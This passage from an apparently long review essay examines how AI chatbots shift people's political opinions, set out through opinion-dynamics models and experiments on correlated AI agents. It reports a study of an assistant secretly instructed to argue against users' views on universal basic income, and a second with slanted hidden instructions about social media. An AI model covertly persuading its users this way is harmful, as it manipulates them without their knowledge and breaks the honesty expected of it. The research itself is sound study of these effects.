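In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the contest with human experts after five to ten months, and 2,782 of them rated the same statements again. Among these people, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the researchers' fundraising experiment, AI systems had raised donations to a charity by much more than canvassers had, but neither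 group had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

These figures do not fit a constant rate of decay. An effect that lost 60 per cent of its size every month would be down to 1 per cent after five months, but about 14 per cent of the AI systems' effect remained after a typical gap of ten months. The two experiments used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough. Plausibly, most of the shift fades within weeks and a small part lasts. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the fading part behaves like a temporary departure from a person's first opinion, while the lasting part would have to be represented as a change in that first opinion.

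### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

Participants in these experiments talked about politics because the researchers paid them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that discussed politics only when the subject came up. They built a general assistant with web search, voice and image functions, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After participants had spent four weeks getting familiar with it, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks, from early August to late September 2026.

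In the stealth group, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against each participant's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could argue at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only where the point fitted naturally. The control group and a third group used the same assistant without this instruction. During the final survey, the third group had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, while the other two groups chatted about autumn. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

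All participants had given informed consent. The researchers had told them how long the study would take, what it paid and that they might be exposed to persuasive information, so they knew persuasion was possible even though the assistant never announced it. Review boards at Yale and Columbia judged the study exempt from full ethical review.

The assistant found far fewer openings to mention basic income than the team had expected. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the home page for all three groups, which raised the figure to 60 per cent by the end. Basic income came up in about 3.4 per cent of the stealth group's conversations.

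Of the people randomised, 2,566 completed the final survey. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale, with a confidence interval that just touches zero. A single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. By that measure, hidden persuasion changed the vote by 1 percentage point (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

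A participant who stood one point to their own side of the middle of the scale was three points away from the position the chatbot argued for. Assuming participants started there, the open conversation had a weight of about 0.16. The hidden campaign had a total weight of about 0.017 over eight weeks, or 0.002 a week.

The sample was more Democratic and more politically engaged than the electorate, and participants were paid to use the assistant, which probably gave it more chances to influence them than ordinary use would. But this experiment changed only the model's instructions, and a determined company could also train a model to persuade or could slant the model's sources. The researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the first effect was so small, so they did not measure how long either effect lasted.

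### Why the hidden campaign had a tenth of the effect

Part of the gap comes from dilution, because people also used the AI for other things. The instruction raised the share of people who saw at least one argument for the assigned side by only 51 percentage points. If it had no effect on anyone else, its effect on those who saw one was 0.068 standard deviations, twice the overall figure but still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Dilution lowers the weight per week but not the weight of a relevant conversation, as in the earlier calculation about ChatGPT's audience.

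Timing may account for another factor of two. The open conversation took place minutes before the survey, whereas a stealth argument could come weeks before it. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect of receiving an argument was 0.14 standard deviations. This estimate is uncertain because the group was small and people's own behaviour determined who was in it. If it is right, β is higher at the moment of contact than the final survey's estimate, and falls as people forget.

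Attention probably explains much of the remaining difference, a factor of about 2.6. Stealth conversations devoted a median of 54 words to basic income, while open ones contained 212. Someone who asks for help with a budget may also pay little attention to a remark about government policy. In that case β itself is smaller, because a passing remark is a weaker source than a discussion. Velez and colleagues also report that people with more openings did not shift more, although they met 2.4 times as many persuasive arguments. This is weak evidence against an effect of exposure, because growth in proportion to exposure would have produced a difference of only about 0.03 standard deviations between the top and bottom thirds, too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

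If participants guess what the researchers want to hear, the survey setting could exaggerate the open conversation's effect, and the true β would be lower than 0.16 even for people who do discuss the subject. But answers given to please a researcher are unlikely to last for months, as some of the effect did in the contest with human experts. An earlier test on the same platform also supports a real effect. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had a hidden instruction either to defend social media or to give a balanced view. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. The effect was 0.10 after three weeks and no longer detectable after nine. Hidden persuasion can evidently work for a time when people have the relevant conversation.

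Both groups heard about basic income, so the topic cannot explain the gap, but it does limit how far the result applies to other issues. The team chose basic income because few people have fixed views on it and it connects to everyday questions about work and money. Immigration came up in only 0.3 per cent of conversations on the platform and abortion in 0.04 per cent, so an assistant would have fewer chances to raise them. The weight is probably lower on such issues too. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes. If those voters began at least 50 points away from full support on a 100-point scale, the weight was below 0.08.

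Repeated persuasion can also reduce trust in the source. Compared with the control group, the stealth group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and was slightly less willing to keep using it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT argued against economic misconceptions held by 2,144 people in the United States. ChatGPT persuaded people less when they had first read that it was biased against their party. A fixed β leaves out this response and may overstate how much a source can persuade people once they suspect its motives.

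### Default answers and suggested wording

An AI system can also shift opinions when nobody has told it to persuade. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,912 people in the United States read summaries about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Some read summaries from Wikipedia and others read GPT-4o's default summaries, which were also factually accurate. Those who read the default summaries gave answers on related political questions that were 0.1 points more liberal on a five-point scale than those of the Wikipedia readers. Summaries with a deliberate liberal slant had about twice that effect. The default effect appeared in the whole sample but was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, and the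 experiment covered only two events.

This result does not give a value for β, because both groups read something. If readers gave both texts the same weight, β, the difference between the groups is β times the distance between the texts' positions. The observed difference could come from a weight of 0.2 and a distance of half a point, or from a weight of 0.1 and a distance of one point. An assistant can therefore have a high β and little visible effect if it says much the same as the source it replaces.

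AI models also change people's minds when they haven't been instructed to persuade. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 people in the United States each chat with one of six popular models. Most people discussed policy proposals, while a control group discussed travel. About 44 per cent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. The average shifts tended to go in the same direction as those in earlier deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens study an issue and discuss it with one another and with experts. The researchers found no reliable difference between the six models' effects.

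If all these users had moved towards one fixed position with a weight of 0.2, the spread of their opinions would have shrunk by a fifth. Instead it rose slightly after the conversations, although the rise was not clearly different from the change in the control group. One possible reason is that a chatbot's replies depend on what the user has said, so people with different views hear different arguments. If so, the model of a source with one position for everybody is a better description of a chatbot instructed to persuade than of a default assistant.

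In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) gave people automatic suggestions that favoured one side as they wrote about subjects such as the death penalty. Across two experiments with 2,582 participants in total, people's attitudes afterwards moved towards the suggestions. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that the second experiment measured opinions weeks beforehand and that the control group's opinions did not shift. The researchers deliberately biased the suggestions, so the experiments test whether biased suggestions can change attitudes and do not show how biased ordinary writing tools are.

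According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, even participants who accepted none of the suggested text shifted their views. Most did not notice any bias, and warnings before or after the task made no difference. So a person's β for a writing tool may be above zero even if they would deny relying on it.

### One large push or a small one every day

In an influence network, a single conversation with an AI changes p once, and the person's other sources and first opinion then determine what happens to the shift. Talking to an AI daily adds the term βa to every round, as with the fixed source described earlier.

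Suppose a person starts 50 points away from an AI system's position and loses 3 per cent of any shift each day, which leaves 40 per cent after a month. One conversation with a weight of 0.2 moves them 10 points. A contact with a weight of 0.002 moves them only 0.1 points on the first day, but it is repeated every day.

| Day | Shift left from one conversation (points) | Shift from daily contact (points) |
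|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| 60 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 180 | 0.04 | 3.0 |

The effect of the daily contact overtakes that of the conversation after about seven weeks. It then levels off at 3 points, because each day's push only replaces what has faded. If 14 per cent of the conversation's 10-point effect never faded, 1.4 points would remain. Under pure averaging, a single 10-point push to everyone would not fade at all, and the effect of the daily contact would not level off at 3 points.

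The field experiment is compatible with very different long-run outcomes. If the effect of stealth arguments fades by 3 per cent a day, most of the possible shift had already happened after eight weeks, and continuing would have moved people only about 2 per cent of the way to the assistant's position. If the effect does not fade, a weight of 0.002 a week would move people halfway there in about six years. The weekly surveys showed no clear increase over time, but their margins of error were too wide to rule out slow growth. Hackenburg and colleagues, who measured how the effect of a single conversation fades, list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

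Experiments on scattered individuals may also underestimate how far views shift when everyone uses the same assistant. The participants' friends have not talked to the chatbot, and their influence may cause some of the fading. When the friends use it too, they no longer pull the participant all the way back. If half of the 3 per cent daily loss in the example comes from unchanged friends, the shift from daily contact would level off at 5.8 points instead of 3 once everyone uses the assistant.

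## What happens when the AI learns from the people it influences

An AI system that learns from its users changes as they change, so its future output depends partly on its effect on people today. People's beliefs reach the system through the text they write, which developers collect for training, and through the answers they rate and select. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) describes a loop in which developers retrain models on the outputs that users picked, edited or shared, while those outputs change what users like. Even people paid to label training data may pass the work to another AI model, as *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) points out. He, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas*, argue more generally that AI affects ideas as a producer, a mediator and a receiver of information.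 Theirs is a position paper, but others have modeled the loop between producing and receiving mathematically.

### The AI aggregator

Acemoglu and colleagues use the term "AI aggregator" for a system that learns from a population's beliefs and feeds a combined answer back to it. In their model, n people each start with an independent estimate of an unknown number. The estimates are correct on average and equally reliable, and nobody receives further evidence. People then influence one another under the DeGroot rule.

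In each round the aggregator takes in a weighted average of current beliefs:

m(t) = α₁p₁(t) + … + αₙpₙ(t).

The training weights α add up to 1. A group has a high training weight if its members write a lot or attract attention online, or if the developer deliberately counts their text more heavily. The system's output a then moves part of the way towards the average:

a(t+1) = ρa(t) + (1 − ρ)m(t).

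The refresh parameter ρ is the share of its previous output that the system keeps, so a low value means fast updating. With ρ = 0.5, half of the output is new in every round, and with ρ = 0.98 only 2 per cent is. People combine the output with what they hear from one another, according to their AI reliance β:

p_i(t+1) = (1 − β_i)[T_i1 p₁(t) + … + T_in pₙ(t)] + β_i a(t).

The aggregator's first output is the weighted average of people's first beliefs, and they receive it after one round of talking among themselves.

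If the human network meets the usual conditions for agreement, people and the AI system converge on one consensus, c. Because all the first estimates are equally reliable, the best possible consensus is their simple average. The learning gap is the distance between c and that average. The AI system improves learning if the gap is smaller with it than without it.

Theorem 1 of the paper gives the consensus directly from the first beliefs p(0):

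c = (α + zT)p(0) / (1 + z₁ + … + zₙ), where z = (1 − ρ)α[I − (I − B)T]⁻¹.

B is a matrix with people's reliances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse adds up all chains of listening, of any length, that bypass the AI system. The number z_j is the influence of person j's opinion on a scale where the AI system's output has an influence of 1. The term αp(0) is the system's first output, and Tp(0) lists people's opinions after their first round of talk. The formula averages the output and these opinions, weighting each by its influence.

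If everyone relies on the system to the same degree, β, its first output accounts for a share β/(β + 1 − ρ) of the consensus. This is Golub and Jackson's formula for a hub, where 1 − ρ is the weight the hub gives to other people.

### A majority and a minority

Suppose a majority is twice as large as a minority (π = 2), and two people from the same group are five times as likely to have a link as two people from different groups. This ratio, h = 5, measures homophily, the tendency of people to have more links with others like themselves. Members of the majority then give 10/11 of their human attention to their own group, and members of the minority give 5/7 to theirs. The majority's fair share of the influence is its share of the population, 0.667. Without AI it gets 22/29, or 0.759, because the minority gives 2/7 of its attention to the majority and the majority gives only 1/11 of its attention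 to the minority.

Now add an aggregator with β = 0.2 for everyone, ρ = 0.5 and 90 per cent of its training weight on the majority. With one row for each group, the inverse matrix in Theorem 1 has the rows (4.275, 0.725) and (2.280, 2.720). Weighting these rows by 0.9 and 0.1 and multiplying by 1 − ρ gives z = (2.038, 0.462). If the majority starts at 1 and the minority at 0, the consensus equals the majority's share of the influence. After one round of talk the groups stand at 0.909 and 0.286, so the share is

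(0.9 + 2.038 × 0.909 + 0.462 × 0.286) / 3.5 = 0.824.

The same calculation for other training weights gives these results.

| Training weight on the majority | Majority's share of the influence | Learning gap |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.759 | 0.092 |
| 0.9 | 0.824 | 0.157 |
| 0.667 | 0.716 | 0.049 |
| 0.5 | 0.639 | 0.028 |

If the majority's average estimate is 60 and the minority's is 30, the best available answer is 50. The population settles at 52.8 without AI, at 54.7 with the majority-heavy system and at 49.2 with equal weights.

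In this example, the aggregator improves learning if the majority's training weight is between 0.36 and 0.76, and a weight of 0.56 closes the gap. Training in proportion to population still gives the majority too much influence, because the minority's beliefs have already moved towards the majority's by the time the system learns from them.

The effect also depends on reliance. At β = 0.002, about the weekly weight that the eight-week field experiment implied for hidden persuasion, the majority-heavy system raises the majority's share only from 0.759 to 0.760. Under pure averaging, a fixed source would eventually bring the whole population to its position even at this reliance, whereas an aggregator without a position of its own can only pull people towards a different mixture of their own beliefs. Low reliance therefore has a small effect even in the long run, unless the system updates so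 slowly that 1 − ρ is also small.

### Fast and slow updating

The next table shows how the majority's share changes with the speed of updating in the same example.

| Training weight on the majority | ρ = 0.1 (fast) | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 (slow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.813 | 0.824 | 0.865 | 0.895 |
| 0.667 | 0.723 | 0.716 | 0.690 | 0.670 |
| 0.5 | 0.659 | 0.639 | 0.565 | 0.509 |

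As updating slows, the majority's share approaches its training weight. The system's first output supplies 18 per cent of the consensus at ρ = 0.1 and 95 per cent at ρ = 0.99. A slow system works like an archive of what people believed before they influenced one another, which helps if the archive represents the population fairly but otherwise does harm. For example, a system with equal training weights and ρ = 0.9 gives the majority too little influence and leaves a larger gap than no AI at all.

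Slow updating makes the outcome easier to predict. Theorem 2 concerns a developer who does not know who uses the AI system or how segregated the population is. Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether any training weight would improve learning for every combination of reliance in the two groups and every level of homophily in a range that starts above 2π and ends above 20π. They prove that there is a threshold, ρ*, below which the set of such weights has measure zero, so it contains no interval, however short, from which the developer could choose. When ρ is above the threshold, a range of weights improves learning in all these cases.

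When h = 5 and ρ = 0.5, no single training weight for the majority lets the AI system improve learning under every pattern of use. If the majority barely uses the system, the weight must be below about 0.54. Any majority opinion in the output then takes attention that minority members would mostly have given one another, so the output must consist largely of minority views. If the majority relies on the system almost completely and the minority barely uses it, the weight must be above about 0.61, or the majority loses too much influence. At h = 40, the limits are much further apart, at 0.13 and 0.89. With slower updating, at ρ = 0.9 and h = 5, any weight between about 0.58 and 0.69 works for every pattern of use.

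The paper's proof places the threshold at 0.5 or higher. For a majority twice the minority's size and homophily between 4 and 40, the bounds in the proof put it at about 0.98, so the system could replace only about 2 per cent of its output in each round. The theorem's test is very demanding, however, because a single weight has to work even if one group ignores the system and the other believes almost nothing else. The paper's appendix proves that if the developer knows the network and the pattern of use exactly, some interval of training weights improves learning at any speed. A developer with rough knowledge of both would fall between these two cases.

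### Segregation and extra weight for the minority

Training data that over-represents a majority does more harm in a segregated society. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if both groups rely equally on the AI aggregator and the majority's training weight exceeds π²/(π² + 1), the aggregator always worsens learning, and the harm grows with homophily. For π = 2, the threshold is 0.8, which is also the largest share of influence that segregation alone can give the majority.

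A developer might respond by giving the minority more than half of the training weight. The paper finds that, when reliance is low enough, this improves learning only at intermediate levels of segregation. The next table compares a majority-heavy system with one that gives the majority a weight of 0.4, again with β = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5. The fair share is 0.667 throughout.

| Homophily h | Majority's share without AI | With a training weight of 0.9 | With a training weight of 0.4 |
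|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.714 | 0.778 | 0.607 |
| 5 | 0.759 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| 20 | 0.788 | 0.869 | 0.509 |

The system with a weight of 0.4 improves learning when h is between about 2.5 and 10. In a population less segregated than this, the majority has little excess influence to correct, so the extra weight on the minority overcorrects. In a more segregated one, the two groups hardly listen to each other and the AI system becomes the main channel between them, so the consensus approaches whatever weights the system was trained with.

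These calculations hold the training weights constant. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes feedback that shrinks one group's share of the data with each round of training and, in extreme cases, removes the group from the data entirely. If this happened to the minority here, the majority's training weight would rise towards 1, passing through the range that improves learning and into the range that worsens it.

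### One global system or several local ones

Acemoglu and colleagues then compare a single global aggregator with local ones, which could be specialised AI models, local newspapers or professional bodies. There are now two topics. The majority has first-hand information about topic 1 and the minority about topic 2. For example, one group might be hospital staff and the other workers in a local industry. On each topic, the informed group starts at 1, the best available answer, and the uninformed group starts at 0. Each local aggregator learns only from the group that knows its topic, and that group also relies on it more than the other group does.

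The errors below are again for π = 2, h = 5 and ρ = 0.5. Everyone gives the global system a weight of 0.2. People give their own group's local system a weight of 0.2 and the other group's a weight of 0.1.

| System | Error on topic 1 | Error on topic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Global, 90 per cent of training weight on the majority | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Global, equal training weights | 0.36 | 0.64 |
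| Two local systems | 0.14 | 0.49 |

The paper proves that local aggregators always improve learning on both topics compared with no aggregator, and that replacing them with one global aggregator makes learning worse on at least one topic. If the majority ends up with a share w of the influence, the global aggregator's error is 1 − w on the majority's topic and w on the minority's. These errors always add up to 1, so reducing one raises the other by the same amount. The errors with no aggregator add up to 1 for the same reason. Local aggregators reduce both of those errors, so their own errors add up to less than 1, and the global aggregator cannot match them on both topics.

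This result depends on two assumptions that may not hold for language models. First, people who know nothing about a topic still state a belief of 0, and the global system learns from that 0 as if it were information. If they said nothing instead, the errors would no longer have to add up to 1. Second, the global system has to use the same training weights for every topic. A single language model that gave more weight to doctors' writing on medical questions and to farmers' writing on crops would behave more like a set of local aggregators. The advantage of learning about each topic from those who know it probably holds in more realistic models too, but it is not by itself a reason to prefer many small AI systems to one large one.

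### When new evidence keeps arriving

In the aggregator model, nobody learns anything new about the world after the start. Suppose instead that people give 5 per cent of their weight in every round to fresh, unbiased evidence. The truth then acts like a source with a fixed position, so everyone's opinion approaches it on average, whatever the training weights are. The AI system changes only how fast this happens. Without AI, the error halves about every 14 rounds. With β = 0.2, it halves every 19 rounds if the system updates quickly (ρ = 0.5) and every 177 rounds if it updates slowly (ρ = 0.98). Slow updating protects the population's first beliefs from distortion, but it also makes their mistakes last longer. The case for it therefore probably fails on questions where evidence keeps arriving or the facts change, and is stronger when all the evidence is already in.

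Steady evidence might also stop arriving if AI advice removed people's incentive to look for it, a possibility that *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) analyses. Even when evidence keeps arriving, people can stop responding to it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this with one language model and N − 1 people who each make a new, noisy measurement of the same quantity in every round. Each belief consists of an estimate and a level of confidence in it. The language model combines its users' beliefs, weighting their confidence by λ₁. The users then combine the model's belief with their own measurements, weighting its confidence by λ₂.

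The users' mistake is to treat the model's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own beliefs. Their confidence comes back to them and they count it again. One trip around the loop multiplies it by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this number is below 1, the echoes fade and everyone's beliefs eventually approach the truth as measurements accumulate. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while new evidence arrives at a constant rate. After 50 rounds, an echo has 117 times its original weight at 1.1, but only half of one per cent of it at 0.9. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each of these values. Beliefs approached the truth at 0.9, but every simulation at 1.1 settled on a false value. They call this irreversible entrenchment "lock-in".

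The threshold for lock-in assumes that the language model adds up its users' confidence without limit. On that assumption, the trust parameters λ₁ and λ₂ need only be slightly above 0.1 with 100 users, and far less trust would seem to be enough with a million. If the model averages its users' confidence instead, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the number of users cancels out. Lock-in then happens only if λ₂ is above 1, which means that people trust the model's stated belief more than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to reduce their trust as a group grows. The warning about double counting is therefore more robust than the threshold.

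The two ways of modelling new evidence lead to opposite results because they handle confidence differently. People who always give new evidence 5 per cent of the weight never stop learning. In the lock-in model, people become more and more certain, so each new measurement changes their minds less than the last.

Double counting is a mistake about where information came from, so tracking sources should reduce it. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tests this with language models trained to recognise when several reports go back to the same evidence. In each of three rounds of a simulated loop, the model received one report derived from AI output, plus repetitions of it from one to three simulated people, with more repetition when the model was more confident. None of these reports added evidence. On average, the training reduced errors by 65 to 77 per cent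 in a Qwen model and by 79 to 91 per cent in a Phi model, depending on which of three error measures was used. No real people took part, and outside a simulation the origin of a claim is often hard to trace.

### Errors that grow as people share them

Averaging can spread an error but cannot make it larger than the largest error someone already has. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) removes this limit by letting resharing and ranking algorithms multiply an error by a factor A as it passes between people. The model tracks the size of people's errors and of the AI system's error. In each round, people lose a fraction δ of their errors by checking facts or forgetting. They get a share μ of their information from AI, and the AI system retrains on a mixture of old data and what people now believe.

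If nobody filters the AI system's output, combining their equations shows that errors die out when

(1 − δ)[(1 − μ)A + μ] < 1.

When a fifth of information comes from AI and 10 per cent of errors disappear in each round, errors shrink only if A is below about 1.14. Above that value, even a tiny initial error keeps growing without anyone trying to mislead. If A is 1, as in ordinary averaging, any amount of checking is enough to make errors shrink. The speed of retraining affects how quickly errors grow or shrink, but not which of the two happens.

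Bos and Bosi also calculate how much filtering of AI output would keep the system stable when the condition fails. They derived their equations for small errors, so the model shows when errors start to grow but not where they would stop. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents a third kind of model, which links human skill, data quality and the AI system's capability. In the paper's simple simulation, the system tips into a state with little variety as reliance on AI increases.

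### Personal answers and independent knowledge

Unlike a chatbot, the aggregator gives everyone the same answer. At the opposite extreme, a system could agree with every user by returning that user's current opinion. If everyone relied on it equally, the consensus in the two-group example would stay at 0.759 but take longer to reach. If only the majority used it, with β = 0.2, the majority's share would rise to 0.797, because people who hear their own opinions repeated change them less and so have more influence on those who do change theirs.

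Personalised answers therefore weaken the conflict over training weights, but differences in use between groups still shift influence. Personalisation does not rule out lock-in either. Qiu and colleagues argue that it only divides one large echo chamber into many small ones. With a single user, their condition for lock-in becomes λ₁λ₂ > 1, so the weights that the user and the system give each other's beliefs must multiply to more than 1, where 1 is full weight.

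A larger departure from the model is that AI systems have knowledge their users lack. They learn from textbooks and scientific papers, and they can check calculations. Suppose a tenth of the aggregator's input comes from such a fixed body of knowledge and the rest from users. The system is then partly a committed agent, and under pure averaging everyone eventually adopts the position that this knowledge supports. With β = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the distance to that position halves about every 47 rounds, or about every 480 if the fixed part is only a hundredth. The shares of influence in the two-group example would then describe a transition period instead of the final state. Whether the AI system improves learning would depend mainly on whether its independent knowledge is correct.

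Language models also seem to have leanings that come from neither their current users nor any evidence. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) placed copies of language models in a network, told them how much weight to give one another and scored the opinions in their replies. The copies usually reached a consensus, but it hardly depended on their starting positions, whereas under the DeGroot rule it should. AI systems also sometimes distort the average they pass on. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites experiments by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot in which interaction with AI amplified initially small biases in human judgement. An aggregator that exaggerates what it learns would worsen learning even if its training weights were ideal under the theoretical model.

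### Tests of the retraining loop

Acemoglu and colleagues report no data. They suggest future experiments that vary an AI system's training weights. Qiu and colleagues tested their hypothesis in two ways.

In the paper's simulations, GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people with opinions on a controversial question, taken from a debate forum on Reddit. The same model also played a supposed expert authority that only summarised the group's current opinions. After repeatedly consulting the authority, the group converged on all four questions tested. On a scale from 0 to 1, its opinion ended near 0.1 or 0.9, even when the average had started close to 0.5. Averaging alone would have kept that group near the middle, so something else moved it towards an extreme. According to the paper, language models tend to favour popular beliefs. The model's own leanings could also have caused the drift, since it played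 every part, and the simulated people received no new evidence that might have corrected them.

In their other test, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models on a free website over about a year. They extracted the ideas in users' messages, focused on those about morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied these ideas were. If new versions of a model learn from users and reinforce what users already think, the variety of users' ideas should start to fall faster when a new version replaces an old one.

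On the study's main measure, the trend in the variety of value-related ideas turned downwards at all three version changes for which it had data. A second analysis followed the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for time, language and other factors. In that analysis, all six measures of variety pointed downwards after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Over the whole period, the variety of value-related ideas fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users.

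These results are weak evidence for the loop. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having newer human data, and people may change what they use it for. Qiu and colleagues say they do not yet know why the drops occurred. Their measure also records which ideas people write about, not whether they believe them, so variety could fall without anyone becoming locked into a false belief. A stronger test would randomly assign people to systems that do or do not learn from their users and measure their beliefs over several updates. AI companies could do this with their own chatbots, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could approximate it with a browser extension that alters the chatbot's answers.

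## How AI agents influence one another

An AI agent is a language model set up to do a task over many steps, for example by writing code, searching the web and exchanging messages. Companies run agents in teams, and researchers use them as panels of judges or as stand-ins for people in simulated societies. If the agents already make the same mistakes, or pick them up by reading one another's text, even a very large group may provide little more information than a few agents.

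### The effective number of agents

Suppose that n agents estimate the same quantity. Their errors are zero on average and have the same variance, σ², and the correlation between any two agents' errors is r. The variance of their average is then

σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

The average of m independent estimates has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of agents, which is the number of independent agents whose average would be equally reliable:

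n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

| Correlation r | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1 million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The formula has a ceiling of 1/r. At r = 0.2, a shared error accounts for a fifth of the variance of each agent's estimate. Averaging more agents cancels out the other four fifths but not the shared fifth, so the average of a million agents is no more accurate than the average of five independent ones. Spreading influence evenly, as Golub and Jackson's condition for a wise crowd requires, does not remove a shared error.

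The statistician Leslie Kish published this correction in 1965 for surveys whose respondents resemble one another. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces its use for correlated votes to papers from 1989 and 1992. The formula applies when a group averages its members' answers or takes a vote. It is much less relevant to a search for something easy to check, such as a proof, where one success among a million attempts is enough.

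### How correlated AI agents are

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated across nine models from seven companies. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more equally correlated judges could not raise that number above about 2.6.

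The panel's majority vote was right for 72.0 per cent of the pairs, while the best single model was right for 71.8 per cent. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine models gave the same answer for 319 pairs, and were wrong on 29 of them. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, since the test deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree. But difficult sentences explain only a small part of the correlation between the models' errors. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among sentences of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell to 0.06.

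A smaller test gave a similar result. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that classified software had a correlation of about 0.52, so their combined evaluations were equivalent to 1.6 independent ones.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested teams of up to 30 agents, which answered questions and could then revise their answers twice. In the debate condition, agents read the whole team's answers before revising, while in the control condition they reread only their own. When 30 agents worked on arithmetic problems without debate, their answers varied about as much as those of six independent agents. With debate, that number fell to 1.8. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, it was about 1.2 with or without debate.

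These numbers measure all agreement, including agreement on the right answer, so a low number can just mean that the questions were easy. But debate did not make the teams noticeably more accurate than rereading did. Mixing models from three developers raised the ceiling from 1.8 to 2.9 on the arithmetic problems and from 1.2 to about 1.8 on the others. Kohli's panel used models from seven companies and was still worth only about two judges, so the benefit of mixing developers is limited.

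In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of interaction from what the same agents do alone. They gave 25 copies of a small open model different roles, such as nurse or accountant, and different opinions on a political question. Twelve agents started on each side and one was neutral. The agents wrote their views in ten rounds, after reading either other agents' arguments or only their own earlier text.

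The variance of opinion fell by an average of 44 per cent when the agents worked alone. It fell by 70 to 86 per cent in groups, depending on the network, and 98 of 108 groups ended with less variety than the same agents working alone. This shows that agents can lose independence both through the model they share and through what they read. The results do not give a value for r, because the questions had no correct answers. About two-thirds of the groups' total loss had happened by the second round. Fadel and colleagues therefore recommend that people who use agents as independent checks collect their answers before the agents read one another's. Three sets of instructions designed to preserve disagreement mostly delayed the loss by about a round.

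### Do AI populations follow the classic models?

The DeGroot rule would have brought these evenly split groups close to neutral. Instead, in 53 of the 108 runs, every agent that still had a position ended up on the same side. In other experiments, AI agents reportedly followed the classic models closely.

*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated five agents discussing an invented question, "What kind of person is Noah?", for 20 rounds. Software scored how positive each message was, and the researchers estimated the influence weights that best reproduced the scores. The DeGroot rule fitted agents based on DeepSeek V3 almost perfectly, but fitted those based on Mistral Large much less well. When agents could also reread their first opinions, the estimated susceptibilities of the five models tested ranged from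 0.82 to 0.98.

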